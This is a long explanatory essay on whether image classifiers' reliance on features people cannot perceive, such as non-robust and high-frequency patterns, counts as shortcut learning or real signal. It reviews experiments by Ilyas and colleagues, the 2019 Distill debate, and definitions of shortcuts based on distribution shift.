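# Whether predictive features that humans cannot perceive are shortcuts or legitimate signal

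## Predictive features, changes in the data, and what people can see

Machine learning systems that classify photographs, medical scans or texts learn from examples, and they often come to rely on patterns that people do not detect in the same material. These patterns also predict the correct answer in new data from the same source. Researchers disagree about whether to call them shortcuts or real signal. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, count patterns "almost invisible to the human eye" among the shortcuts that networks take instead of learning the intended solution. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, treat them as real signal, as natural to a classifier as a tail or a pair of ears. A developer will try to remove a pattern considered a shortcut but will want to keep one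 considered signal.

Suppose two programs sort photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, and both label 95% of a set of new photographs correctly. The outline program uses the animal's shape. The pattern program uses a faint texture in the pixels that differs between the cat and dog pictures. The texture shifts brightness by one step up or down on a 256-level scale, and nobody can see it. Is using this texture cheating?

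The example is invented, but the pattern program has real counterparts. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) filtered photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, until only the finest detail remained. The detail was so faint that they had to rescale the pixel values to show it in print. Models trained and tested on the filtered pictures still classified about half of them correctly.

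### What a classifier is and what a test establishes

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as the grid of numbers that makes up a photograph, and returns a label. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function that turns an input into a single number, such as how furry the image is, how bright its upper left corner is, or how strongly a given pixel pattern is present. Suppose the two classes are coded as *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. The classifier multiplies each feature *f*(*x*) by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant, and takes the sign of the sum as its label. In a deep network, training shapes the features as well as the weights.

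A feature *f*, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, is predictive if the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) over the data is above zero, where *y* is the label of input *x*. A feature with a negative average is also predictive, because flipping its sign makes the average positive. Training looks for weights that make the weighted sum of the features agree with the labels. Neither the definition nor the training depends on whether a person could notice the feature.

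Developers usually check the result by measuring accuracy on a random part of the data that they set aside before training. This is a same-distribution test, also called an i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") test. It exposes a program that has merely memorised its training pictures, and it supports a forecast of average accuracy, but only on future data from the same source. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of a common image network that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. On the ordinary ImageNet test, their accuracy averaged 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, so a buyer would have had no reason to prefer one copy. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose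 to 2.4 points. On average, any two copies disagreed on about 16% of the ordinary test images and about 51% of the images in ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

Even networks with the same design and training data can therefore get equal scores while using different rules. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) concludes that a test on data from the same distribution is not a reliable way to choose a model for changed conditions. It also warns that a good score under one change may be an accident.

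### Shifts and perturbations

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets later, such as another camera, another season or another hospital. Different shifts affect the cat-and-dog programs differently. If a website compresses the photographs again, the faint pattern may vanish while the outlines survive, but if furniture half hides the animals, the outlines are partly lost and the pattern may survive. Anyone who claims that a model fails when the data change therefore has to specify which changes count. The intended shift is the range of changed conditions under which a model's makers or users need it to keep working.

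An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to alter the model's prediction. The attacker usually works out whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the model's error, moves every pixel slightly in the direction that increases it, and repeats, keeping each pixel's total change within a fixed limit. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) set this limit at 8 steps out of 255, about 3% of the brightness range, on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. That would be more than enough to change the pattern program's prediction, because the pattern differs from its surroundings by one step and a two-step change reverses it. The same two-step change barely affects the outline of a dark dog against a pale wall.

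Ilyas and colleagues use this difference to distinguish robust features from non-robust ones. A robust feature stays correlated with the label under every allowed perturbation. Formally, if we take the lowest value of *y* · *f*(*x* + *δ*) that any allowed perturbation *δ* can produce for each input, the average of these values is above zero. A non-robust feature is predictive on unperturbed data, but an allowed perturbation can reverse its correlation with the label. Adversarial training, in which a model learns from perturbed inputs with their correct labels, discourages reliance on non-robust features. Without it, networks readily use these features, and in some experiments they learn almost entirely from them.

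### Two shortcuts in plain sight

The standard examples of shortcuts involve features that anyone can see. A classifier trained mostly on images of cows in pastures can score well by detecting grass, but will then miss a cow on a beach. The example goes back to Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), who ran three photographs of cows through a commercial image tagger in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*. The tagger returned "cow" with 99% confidence for a photograph taken in an Alpine pasture. Its top five labels for one taken at the shore included "water" and "beach" but no animal, and for the other photograph it returned "mammal" but not "cow". The three photographs illustrate the failure but don't isolate its cause, since nobody changed the grass while keeping everything else the same.

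The same paper has better evidence, from motion-triggered wildlife cameras at fixed spots in the American Southwest. A network trained on images from ten locations misclassified 19% of new images from those locations and 41% of images from nine others, although the mix of species was similar. When Beery and colleagues cropped the pictures to the animal, the error rates fell to 8% and 20%. The error rate was still more than twice as high at new locations, so the scenery around the animal can hardly explain the whole difference.

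The medical counterpart is a model that predicts pneumonia from a metal token. Radiology technicians place the token on the patient to mark left or right, and its appearance in the corner of the X-ray differs between hospitals. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, pooled chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of the images were labeled "pneumonia", with X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% were. They scored their model by AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The model scored 0.931 on held-out images from the same two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking the pooled images by hospital alone gave 0.861. When the researchers drew training sets in which pneumonia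 was equally common at both hospitals, the gap between familiar and unfamiliar hospitals nearly disappeared (0.739 against 0.732).

The token matters less in the study than in retellings of it. Zech and colleagues found that a separate network, which they had trained to identify the hospital, used the token but could do so without it. In a sample of 100 images from the National Institutes of Health, an average of 36 out of 49 image regions were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. The researchers suspect subtle differences in how hospitals take, process and compress their images, so the textbook case of a visible shortcut may well also involve one that people cannot see.

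Traces of this kind are common. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, examined 47 encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. From those numbers alone, a simple classifier could often identify which of six compression levels had been applied to the picture, and with the best encoders it was right more than 80% of the time. The same imperceptible traces could point towards the correct class or away from it, depending on whether the pictures that shared the test picture's compression level were those of the correct class or those of other classes.

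### Three ways in which a feature can escape people

*Its contrast is below the visual threshold.* The contrast threshold is the lowest contrast at which a person can detect a pattern, and it depends on how fine the pattern is. *The Pattern of Retinal Ganglion Cell Loss* reports that 15 observers with normal sight were most sensitive at about 2.2 light-and-dark cycles per degree of the visual field, where they could detect a contrast of roughly 0.65%. *Beauty and the beholder* reports a usual peak nearer 4 cycles per degree and a sharp drop in sensitivity for finer patterns.

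High-frequency image content is the leading example. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Slow, broad waves carry coarse information, such as the boundary between sand and water on a beach, and rapid, narrow waves carry fine detail, such as the pole of a distant parasol (both examples are from *The Curve Visible on the Campbell-Robson Chart*). In ordinary photographs the most rapid waves are usually weak, so people overlook them, but a network receives them as numbers like any others.

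Striking examples make networks' dependence on high-frequency content look clearer than it is. In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) show eight CIFAR-10 pictures, selected to make the point, that a network classified correctly from the high frequencies alone and wrongly from the low frequencies, although the low-frequency version looks almost identical to the original. When they trained networks on high frequencies only and tested them on ordinary pictures, accuracy was between 9% and 20%, compared with 10% for guessing. Training on low frequencies gave 62% to 77%. Yin and colleagues got their much better result by filtering the test pictures as well as the training pictures, which avoided a distribution shift. *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification* (2022) likewise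 finds that networks use high frequencies much less than low and middle ones.

*Some predictive features are visible, but nobody attends to them.* At Mount Sinai, the emergency department's portable X-rays were archived with black and white inverted and with distinctive lettering. A network distinguished them from the inpatient wards' X-rays without error. An inverted image is easy to see, but someone looking for pneumonia looks at the lungs, and Zech and colleagues noticed the difference only when they went through the images by hand.

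Some predictive features have parts that people can see, but the combination has no name and does not form a whole that the eye takes in at once. Geirhos and colleagues describe a toy task, telling stars from moons, that a program can solve by counting white pixels because the moons are smaller. Every white pixel is visible, but if the areas differed by only 2%, nobody would see the difference, while the program would count the pixels as easily as before. Similarly, a photograph classifier may compute a weighted sum of the brightness of a hundred scattered spots that does not correspond to anything a viewer would pick out.

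Amplifying a faint pattern or pointing out a neglected one can help people see it, but neither remedy helps much with a combination for which they have no concept.

### Invisible, non-robust and high-frequency

Invisibility, non-robustness and high frequency are different properties of a feature, though they often occur together. Whether a feature is invisible depends on the human observer, whether it is non-robust depends on the labels and the allowed perturbations, and whether it is high-frequency depends only on the image. The pattern program's faint texture has all three properties, so they are easy to confuse.

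People can read small black print on white paper, which is full of high frequencies, but they could not see the low-frequency perturbations that Maiya and colleagues made to larger photographs. Maiya and colleagues also found that attacks on ordinary CIFAR-10 models did most of their damage at high frequencies, and attacks on ImageNet models at low and middle frequencies. They trace the belief that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency noise to early experiments that centred on CIFAR-10. According to *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023), the result depends on the frequencies a given model mainly uses as well as on the dataset. The white-pixel count can be imperceptible and yet robust, because a 3% change in brightness does not turn a black pixel white. A filter that strips out fine detail will therefore miss some invisible features,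 and a model that withstands adversarial attacks may still use features that nobody sees.

### Two candidate definitions

Rules that rely on grass to recognise cows or on the metal token to diagnose pneumonia fail in a new place, and they also differ from how a farmer or a doctor makes the same judgement. They count as shortcuts whether the criterion is failure or difference from human judgement. The faint pattern requires a choice between the two criteria, because it might survive every change that the program's users care about and still be of no use to any human being. Geirhos and colleagues lean towards failure as the criterion, and their taxonomy of decision rules separates shortcuts from intended solutions by testing on changed data. *Towards Human-Understandable Visual Explanations* (2021) starts from perception and proposes removing cues that people can hardly see from a network's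 training data.

A shortcut can be defined as a decision rule that passes tests on data from the training distribution but fails under the change in data it is meant to handle. It can also be defined as a rule that passes those tests but relies on features that people do not perceive or would not use for the task.

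## Experiments in which models learn from patterns people cannot see

The choice between these definitions matters in practice only if real data contain predictive patterns that people cannot see and networks learn them. Ilyas and colleagues tested both points by building training sets in which only such patterns reliably predicted the right label. They trained new networks on these sets and measured how well the networks classified unaltered photographs.

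### Usefulness with and without an attacker

Ilyas and colleagues call a predictive feature "useful" and put a number on its usefulness. With the classes coded and the features scaled as before, a feature *f* is *ρ*-useful, for some *ρ* above zero, if

E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ *ρ*,

where E stands for the average over the data. It is *γ*-robustly useful, for some *γ* above zero, if

E[min *y* · *f*(*x* + *δ*)] ≥ *γ*,

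where the minimum runs over every allowed perturbation *δ*. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

Ordinary training uses only the first condition, whereas adversarial training minimises the worst error that an allowed perturbation can cause, averaged over examples.

A small calculation shows how a feature can be both very useful and very fragile. Suppose an input consists of 400 numbers and belongs to class *y*, which is either +1 or −1. Each number is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0.1*y* and standard deviation 1. The sign of a single number matches the class about 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The sum of all 400 has a mean of 40*y* but a standard deviation of only √400 = 20, because independent variations partly cancel. Its sign is wrong only when the sum falls more than two standard deviations from its mean towards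 the other class, so it matches the class about 97.7% of the time.

If an attacker shifts every number by 0.2 against the label, a fifth of the standard deviation, a person inspecting the numbers one at a time would not notice. But the mean of each number moves from 0.1*y* to −0.1*y*, so the mean of the sum moves from 40*y* to −40*y* and accuracy falls to about 2.3%. The usefulness of the sum, as defined, falls from 0.89 to −0.89.

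Learning a good robust feature does not protect a model that has also learned a non-robust one. Suppose the input also contains a 401st number, which equals *y* in 95% of cases and −*y* in the rest. A shift of 0.2 cannot change its sign, so it is still right 95% of the time under attack. A program that combines this number optimally with the sum is right about 99.2% of the time, so ordinary training would use both. Under attack, the same program is right only about 10% of the time, because the misleading sum usually outweighs the robust number.

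*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) credits Tsipras and colleagues with the idea of adding up many weak patterns in this way. The more inputs there are, the weaker the pattern in each can be. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, and with that many independent inputs a mean of 0.036*y* would give 97.7% accuracy. The pixels of a real photograph are not independent, so the calculation shows only that such features are possible. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) analyses a related model, in which robust features are sparse and non-robust features are dense but easy to perturb. It proves that adversarial training strengthens the learning of robust features and suppresses the learning of non-robust ones.

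### Four artificial training sets

A perturbation that makes a network classify a dog as a cat could add something that real pictures of cats contain but people cannot see, or it could exploit a quirk of that particular network that has nothing to do with cats. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) describes how to find out which. Researchers train a new network on many such perturbed dogs, labeled "cat", and test it on real cats. If the perturbations exploit only quirks, the new network will have learned nothing about real cats.

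Ilyas and colleagues made four training sets from CIFAR-10. They made two of these, the robust set and the non-robust set, by altering one picture until a trained network's internal representation of it closely matched that of another picture.

To build the robust set, the researchers first trained a network adversarially. For each training picture, say a ship, they recorded the numbers in the layer just before the network's final decision. They then picked another training picture at random, say a frog, and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 small steps until it produced nearly the same numbers as the ship. They labeled the result "ship". Because the starting picture was random, whatever remained of the frog had no systematic relation to the label. To a person, the finished pictures look related to their labels. A new network, trained on these pictures without adversarial training, classified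 85.4% of the untouched test pictures correctly. It also kept 48.2% accuracy under a weak attack that reduced a network trained the same way on the original pictures to 4.5%.

The *non-robust set* was made the same way, except that the recorded numbers came from a normally trained network. The frog still looks like a frog, but its label is "ship". A new network trained on these apparently mislabelled pictures scored 87.7% on the untouched test set and had almost no resistance to attack. However, the procedure did not limit how much the pixel values could change from the starting picture, so the pictures may contain some visible trace of the ship.

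Ilyas and colleagues made the other two sets with perturbations of a fixed maximum size. If the maximum change were spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, each color value would move by about 2.3 steps on the 256-level scale.

To build the random-target set, the researchers drew one of the ten classes at random for each picture, perturbed the picture until a normally trained network assigned it to that class, then labeled it as that class. A person sees ordinary photographs, nine out of ten of them with the wrong label. A new network trained on them scored 63.3% on the untouched test set, where guessing gives 10%. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues repeated this procedure on five collections of medical images and also got scores well above chance (*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, 2026).

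In the permuted-target set, the target was always the next class in the list, so every cat got the label "deer" and every dog the label "frog". A person sees ordinary photographs that are all mislabeled. A new network trained on them scored 43.7%.

Both effects were larger on bigger photographs. Ilyas and colleagues grouped some ImageNet classes into nine kinds of animal, such as dogs, turtles and insects. Networks trained on these pictures scored 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with permuted ones, compared with 96.6% after normal training.

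Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) rebuilt all four CIFAR-10 sets in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. The table compares scores from the rebuilt sets on the untouched test set with the original scores.

| Training set | What a person sees | Ilyas and colleagues | Crawford and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Correctly labelled photographs | 95.3% | 94.1% |
| Robust | Altered pictures that look related to their labels | 85.4% | 84.5% |
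| Non-robust | Altered pictures that mostly look mislabelled | 87.7% | 81.5% |
| Random target | Ordinary photographs, nine in ten mislabelled | 63.3% | 62.0% |
| Permuted target | Ordinary photographs, all mislabelled | 43.7% | 33.4% |

### Why the permuted set is the strongest evidence

The permuted set has the lowest score in the table, but that score is the hardest to explain without invisible features. In the random-target set, a picture's visible content is unrelated to its label, so a network that uses only visible content should do no better than guessing. In the permuted set, every picture in a class is given the same wrong label, so all cats are labeled as deer. A network that learned from the visible content of this set would call cats deer and score close to zero on the untouched test set, well below guessing.

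Ilyas and colleagues tested whether the network had also learned the visible association by scoring it again, against test labels shifted by one class. Its answers matched the true labels on 43.7% of the pictures and the shifted labels on 16.2%. The network had learned some of the visible association, but the invisible one had more influence on its answers.

They also ran a control that used an adversarially trained network to compute the perturbations. Small changes to an image rarely change such a network's decision, so these perturbations should add few non-robust features of the target class. The new network then scored 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones, as expected of a network that learns from features people can see.

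The original score does not depend on copying one network's weights into another of the same design. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five different designs on a permuted set made with a single network. The designs that scored higher on real photographs were also fooled more often by the original network's adversarial examples. This fits the idea that different networks are vulnerable to the same perturbations because they learn similar non-robust features.

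### Three objections and the replies

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments on these experiments, with replies from the original team. The journal's overview, *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), reports that two of the commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were initially sceptical but reproduced the results with their own code. No attempt at replication failed, so the debate was about how to interpret the scores.

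In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that small perturbations might introduce traces of robust features. Suppose a robust feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. An attacker who wants a dog picture to be classified as a cat can raise the feature by 0.1, to −0.9, and the picture still clearly shows a dog. But if the labels are random, the feature starts out unrelated to them, and a consistent shift of 0.1 creates a weak correlation from which a network can learn. To measure this leakage, Goh trained a simple classifier on only ten provably robust features. With the random-target set, it scored 23.5% on real test pictures. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but that figure is for ImageNet animal photographs. The CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%, so leakage may explain a good deal more of the random-target result than the comparison suggests. Goh also describes the estimate as a weak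 lower bound.

The same classifier scored 6.8% with the permuted set, which is worse than guessing. Robust features in that set are strongly associated with the wrong class, and a change of 0.1 is too small to reverse this. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed the permuted set for this reason, and Goh agrees that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the set's score. The exchange weakened the random-target result as evidence and strengthened the permuted one.

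In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed perturbations that carry no useful feature by searching for changes that made one network predict the target class while ten similar networks still predicted the true class. When each pixel could change by at most 8 steps out of 255, 98.6% of these attacks fooled the intended network, but only 0.8% fooled a freshly trained one, compared with 52.1% of ordinary attacks. A new network trained on a permuted set built from these perturbations scored 2.5% on the true labels and 75.9% on the shifted ones, because it had learned only the features people can see.

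Nakkiran's toy problem also shows that adversarial perturbations can be mere bugs. The task is to tell nearly black squares from nearly white ones, with a little pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. On a brightness scale from −1 to +1, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9. A deep network trained until it has memorised the wrong labels fails on almost every test square after a change of 0.01. By any reasonable standard this task has no non-robust features, and the fragility comes from overfitting.

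Engstrom and colleagues accepted both results. They wrote that they had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that removing the bugs would therefore not eliminate adversarial examples. They also pointed out that new networks learn nothing from perturbations that fail to transfer to other networks, as their account predicts.

The reply by Engstrom and colleagues is less secure where it stresses that their network followed the invisible association more than the visible one, 43.7% against 16.2%. In Nakkiran's replication with ordinary attacks, which association the network followed more depended on how the attack limited the size of a perturbation. With a limit on the total change to the picture, the new network scored 33.2% on true labels, which measure the invisible association, and 27.3% on shifted labels, which measure the visible one. With a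 limit on each pixel, it scored 23.7% and 40.4%. Both scores on true labels are far above the 2.5% to 2.8% from the featureless perturbations, so networks do learn the invisible features, though they do not always rely on them more than on visible ones.

Nakkiran also considers the definition of a non-robust feature empty, because every dataset has features that meet it. For any robust feature, one can construct a second function that gives the same values on all real data but different values on perturbed inputs, and that function counts as non-robust. Goh's second construction, which mixes a robust feature with a useless fragile one, shows a similar weakness in the definition. Engstrom and colleagues concede that the definition is too loose to exclude such mixtures, but argue that the permuted set does exclude them, because the perturbation would reverse only the useless part and the robust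 part would still indicate the wrong class. The experiment is therefore better evidence than one would expect from the definition.

Nakkiran draws a practical consequence from the permuted set for people who check training data. If someone perturbed every training picture towards the next class but left the correct label in place, the trained network should, by the symmetry of the labels, name the preceding class 43.7% of the time and call many cats birds. Anyone who looked through the training set would see normal pictures with the right labels.

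The last of the three objections is about where the information comes from. *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) reports a similar effect without perturbations. Wallace trained a network briefly, until it reached 63.1% on test pictures, had it label all 50,000 training pictures, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained only on these pictures, with their wrong labels, scored 49.7% on the real test set. In another version, a network that had learned handwritten digits assigned digit labels to pictures of clothes, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on the clothes with these labels recognised 91% of real digits.

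Wallace explains the permuted set as a case of distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers. Even wrong answers carry information, because a network's mistakes reflect patterns it has learned. If the first network tends to label green pictures "frog", a second network trained on a horse in a meadow labelled "frog" learns to associate green with frogs, which is often correct.

Engstrom and colleagues agree that the original network passes knowledge to the new one, but they dispute that this is a rival explanation. They argue that the new network can classify real photographs only if that knowledge is true of real photographs, so it must consist of useful features. Nakkiran's special perturbations support their argument. The pictures altered this way also carry labels that match the original network's answers, but a network trained on them does not learn features that work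 on real photographs.

A smaller demonstration by Wallace is harder to explain with this reply. Wallace gave random labels to 32 points on a plane, so that there was no general pattern to learn, and trained a small network to memorise the labels. A second network, trained only on adversarial versions of the points with wrong labels, recovered 23 of the 32 original labels. Transfer can therefore happen without any real pattern. But Wallace tested the second network on the same 32 points that the first had memorised, whereas Ilyas and colleagues used test pictures that neither network had seen, on which a memorised accident would not help.

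Wallace's results show that learning from wrong labels is not in itself evidence of invisible features, because anyone can see a green background. The evidence for invisibility comes from the strict limit on the perturbations, and it depends on the assumption that people cannot see changes of that size.

### Photographs that look plain grey

All of these experiments use a trained network to produce the perturbations. Yin and colleagues instead filtered ImageNet photographs by spatial frequency, which doesn't require one. Justin Gilmer, a co-author, and Dan Hendrycks brought this work into the *Distill* exchange. Without their low frequencies, the gradual changes across an image, the photographs look plain grey, yet models reached 50% accuracy on them, compared with 0.1% for guessing. When the filter kept only the lowest frequencies and reduced each photograph to a few globs of colour, accuracy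 was still above 30%.

Neither leakage nor distillation can explain the 50%, because no attacker and no second network took part. The predictive detail was in the photographs from the start. But the filter forced the models to use it, so the result doesn't show how much a model relies on fine detail when it has the whole picture. Yin and colleagues also found that adding a single wave pattern to ordinary photographs could push a normally trained model below 30% accuracy. That is evidence that the model is sensitive to such patterns, but not that they ever help it. The permuted set is better evidence that a model can benefit from patterns it is sensitive to, since the new network got its right answers from the perturbations themselves.

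The remaining detail in the grey pictures is also easier to make visible than the permuted features. Rescaling the brightness values reveals it, but nobody has a comparably simple way to show what a perturbed picture of a cat has in common with a picture of a real deer.

Fine detail also contains information about where a picture came from. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, a 2024 paper, models had to identify which collection a photograph came from. They were right 82.0% of the time on reference versions of the pictures and 79.2% of the time when a filter had removed the low frequencies. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) describes a network that identifies which AI model generated an image, with 25 possible answers. The network remained accurate when the researchers removed the low frequencies, which hold most of the visible content, but its accuracy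 collapsed when they removed the high ones.

### Separating shared features from blind spots

The 2019 exchange ended with agreement that adversarial perturbations include both useful features and bugs, but with no way to measure how common each is. Crawford and colleagues proposed one in January 2026. They attack one network, then run the original and perturbed images through four others of the same design that differ only in their random starting values. The four networks' classifications should also change if the perturbation added a feature that networks generally learn from the data, but not if it exploits a flaw specific to the attacked network.

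The measure takes the difference between the four networks' average outputs on the two pictures and divides it by the typical difference between ordinary pictures of the two classes. A value near 1 means the networks' output differs between the perturbed picture and the original about as much as it does between a real deer and a real cat. A value near 0 means the perturbation barely changes their output. Crawford and colleagues call perturbations of this kind adversarial bugs.

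On CIFAR-10, the mix depended strongly on the size of the attack. When the attacker could change each pixel by only one step out of 255, 64.3% of successful attacks scored below 0.1 on the measure. The share fell to 39.6% at three steps, 14.5% at five, and 0.2% at the common limit of eight. Blind spots thus explain most successes of very weak attacks, while attacks of the size researchers usually study work almost entirely through features that the other networks share.

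Two further results suggest that the measure tracks a real difference. Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured perturbed pictures, as they had the training pictures. Of the pictures perturbed by ordinary attacks, 95.1% kept the false label. Of those perturbed by attacks designed not to transfer, like Nakkiran's, only 3.9% kept it, and 85.7% went back to the true one. New networks trained on pictures from these non-transferable attacks scored 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with permuted ones, about as well as guessing or worse.

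The two weaknesses also respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights where small changes do little harm, cut the share of bugs at five steps from 14.5% to 3.8%. But the smallest change that could manipulate a shared feature stayed at about 1.3% of the brightness range. Adversarial training raised that minimum to about 5%. A developer can thus remove many of the bugs without making the model any less dependent on non-robust features.

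Crawford and colleagues also correct the original account of the robust set. A network trained on it in the ordinary way kept only 2.0% accuracy under an eight-step attack, while an adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. Most of the successful attacks on the first network used shared features rather than blind spots. The set was supposed to leave out non-robust features, but the network had apparently learned them anyway, so editing the pictures does not determine which features a network will learn from them.

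The measure assumes, as Crawford and colleagues state openly, that what several networks share comes from the data. But five networks with the same design and training method, trained on the same pictures, could also share a blind spot, so other researchers compare networks that learn by different methods. Researchers also disagree about what causes adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute them mainly to the way networks pack many features into few neurons. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation. They estimate that the images a standard CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to one class spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, whereas natural pictures of the class occupy about 20. Almost any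 picture would then be close to one that the network classifies as a cat, which could explain why small perturbations succeed so easily. However, closeness alone does not explain why a network trained on the perturbations can recognise real photographs, as the results from the permuted set show it can.

### Prediction and legitimacy

Gilmer and Hendrycks agreed that invisible patterns predict labels, and their own 50% result is among the clearest examples. But they regard non-robust features as a special case of a familiar problem, in which models rely on superficial correlations and fail when these change. Engstrom and colleagues welcomed the result as further support for their view that models will rely on useful features even when people find them incomprehensible. The two sides agree about the experiment but disagree about whether to call the pattern superficial or useful.

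The test scores don't show whether the features are shortcuts or legitimate signal, because almost all of them come from pictures of the same origin as the training data. Ilyas and colleagues tested the networks on one separate dataset, CIFAR-10.1, which other researchers had later assembled to resemble the original CIFAR-10. The networks scored 55% after training on random targets and 44% after training on permuted ones. The invisible features therefore still help predict labels in newly collected, similar photographs, but this is a mild change compared with fog, a new camera or a different hospital.

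Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that a model ought to use these features. They call adversarial examples a "fundamentally *human* phenomenon", meaning that the line between robust and non-robust features depends on which changes people consider small. In their theoretical analysis, adversarial training works as a prior, a preference about what the model may learn that comes from the developer rather than the data.

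Even a real feature may not be wanted. Investigators of fake pictures look for the high-frequency traces that reveal which program generated an image. The hospital traces that helped the pneumonia model were also real, but they do not indicate the state of a patient's lungs.

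## Defining a shortcut by failure when the data change

If a shortcut is a rule that fails when conditions change, researchers can test whether the patterns a model uses but humans cannot perceive are shortcuts. The 2019 experiments did little of this testing. Such a test requires choosing which changes to include, and the result often depends on that choice.

### From every possible rule to the intended one

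Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into four nested groups. The first contains every possible rule. The second contains the rules that get the training examples right, including those that only memorise them. The third contains the rules that also do well on test data from the same distribution as the training data. The fourth, the intended solution, also works on data that differ systematically from the training data. Shortcuts are the rules in the third group that fail on such data.

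In the training pictures for the star-and-moon task, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network easily classified new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared in other places, because it had learned their positions. A person would have used shape, though nothing in the training pictures favoured shape over position. A convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because it applies the same small filters all over the picture.

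Counting white pixels, the other rule that solves the task, would still work if the shapes were moved but not if their sizes changed. A program that has passed one test on changed data may therefore still be using a shortcut that another test would reveal. Geirhos and colleagues write that which rule is intended is "clearly in the eye of the beholder".

They also tell a story about rats that they heard from a colleague. The rats seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in the colour of its walls, although rats have only crude colour vision. In fact they were smelling the paint, and the ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell. The smell was a real and reliable cue that the experimenters had overlooked, and it spoiled the experiment because they wanted to study colour vision. It would not have mattered to someone who only wanted the rats to get through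 that particular maze.

Geirhos and colleagues count almost invisible patterns among the shortcuts, but they also write that we do not always intend a program to match the human rule. In medicine or safety-critical work, for instance, we may want it to do better than people. By their taxonomy, then, a pattern that people do not use is a shortcut only if a rule that relies on it fails somewhere that matters.

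### A definition relative to the intended shift

To state this exactly, let *P* be the distribution of the training data. Let *S* be the intended shift, written as a set of distributions, one for each hospital, season or camera with which the model has to work. *A*(*r*, *Q*) is the share of cases from distribution *Q* that rule *r* gets right. Then *r* is a shortcut relative to *S* if

*A*(*r*, *P*) ≥ *a*, but *A*(*r*, *Q*) < *b* for at least one *Q* in *S*.

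Here *a* is the score that counts as doing well and *b* is the score below which the rule has failed. The users have to choose both.

If *S* includes photographs taken in total darkness, a fixed pass mark wrongly makes every rule a shortcut, because every rule fails on them. Geirhos and colleagues avoid this problem by asking that a test on changed data have a well-defined solution, which a test on pure noise lacks. One can build this into the definition by saying that *r* fails on *Q* only if some other available rule does clearly better there.

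The definition applies to a model's whole decision rule rather than to individual features. Two models that classify animals may use the same invisible pattern, and one of them may still classify correctly when the pattern is gone because it has also learned the animals' outlines. A pattern is a shortcut feature only in relation to a rule that fails because it relies on that pattern.

### Relevance instead of failure

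Steinmann and colleagues build on this taxonomy in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024). They start from a ground-truth distribution, an undistorted record of the world that nobody has. Every real dataset is a sample from a distorted version of it. For a given task, some input features are relevant, and a correlation between any other feature and the label is spurious. A model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on a spurious correlation, and this definition does not mention failure.

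Steinmann and colleagues use the running example of a program that sorts photographs of birds into landbirds and waterbirds. Suppose that only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. The signature then predicts the label because of how someone collected the pictures, and an undistorted sample would not contain this correlation. The correlation between waterbirds and water in the background would remain even in a perfect sample, because waterbirds do spend more time on water. Steinmann and colleagues still call it spurious, because the task is to classify the bird by its own characteristics. They add that if the task were instead to classify birds by habitat, the water would be relevant and the bird's appearance would not.

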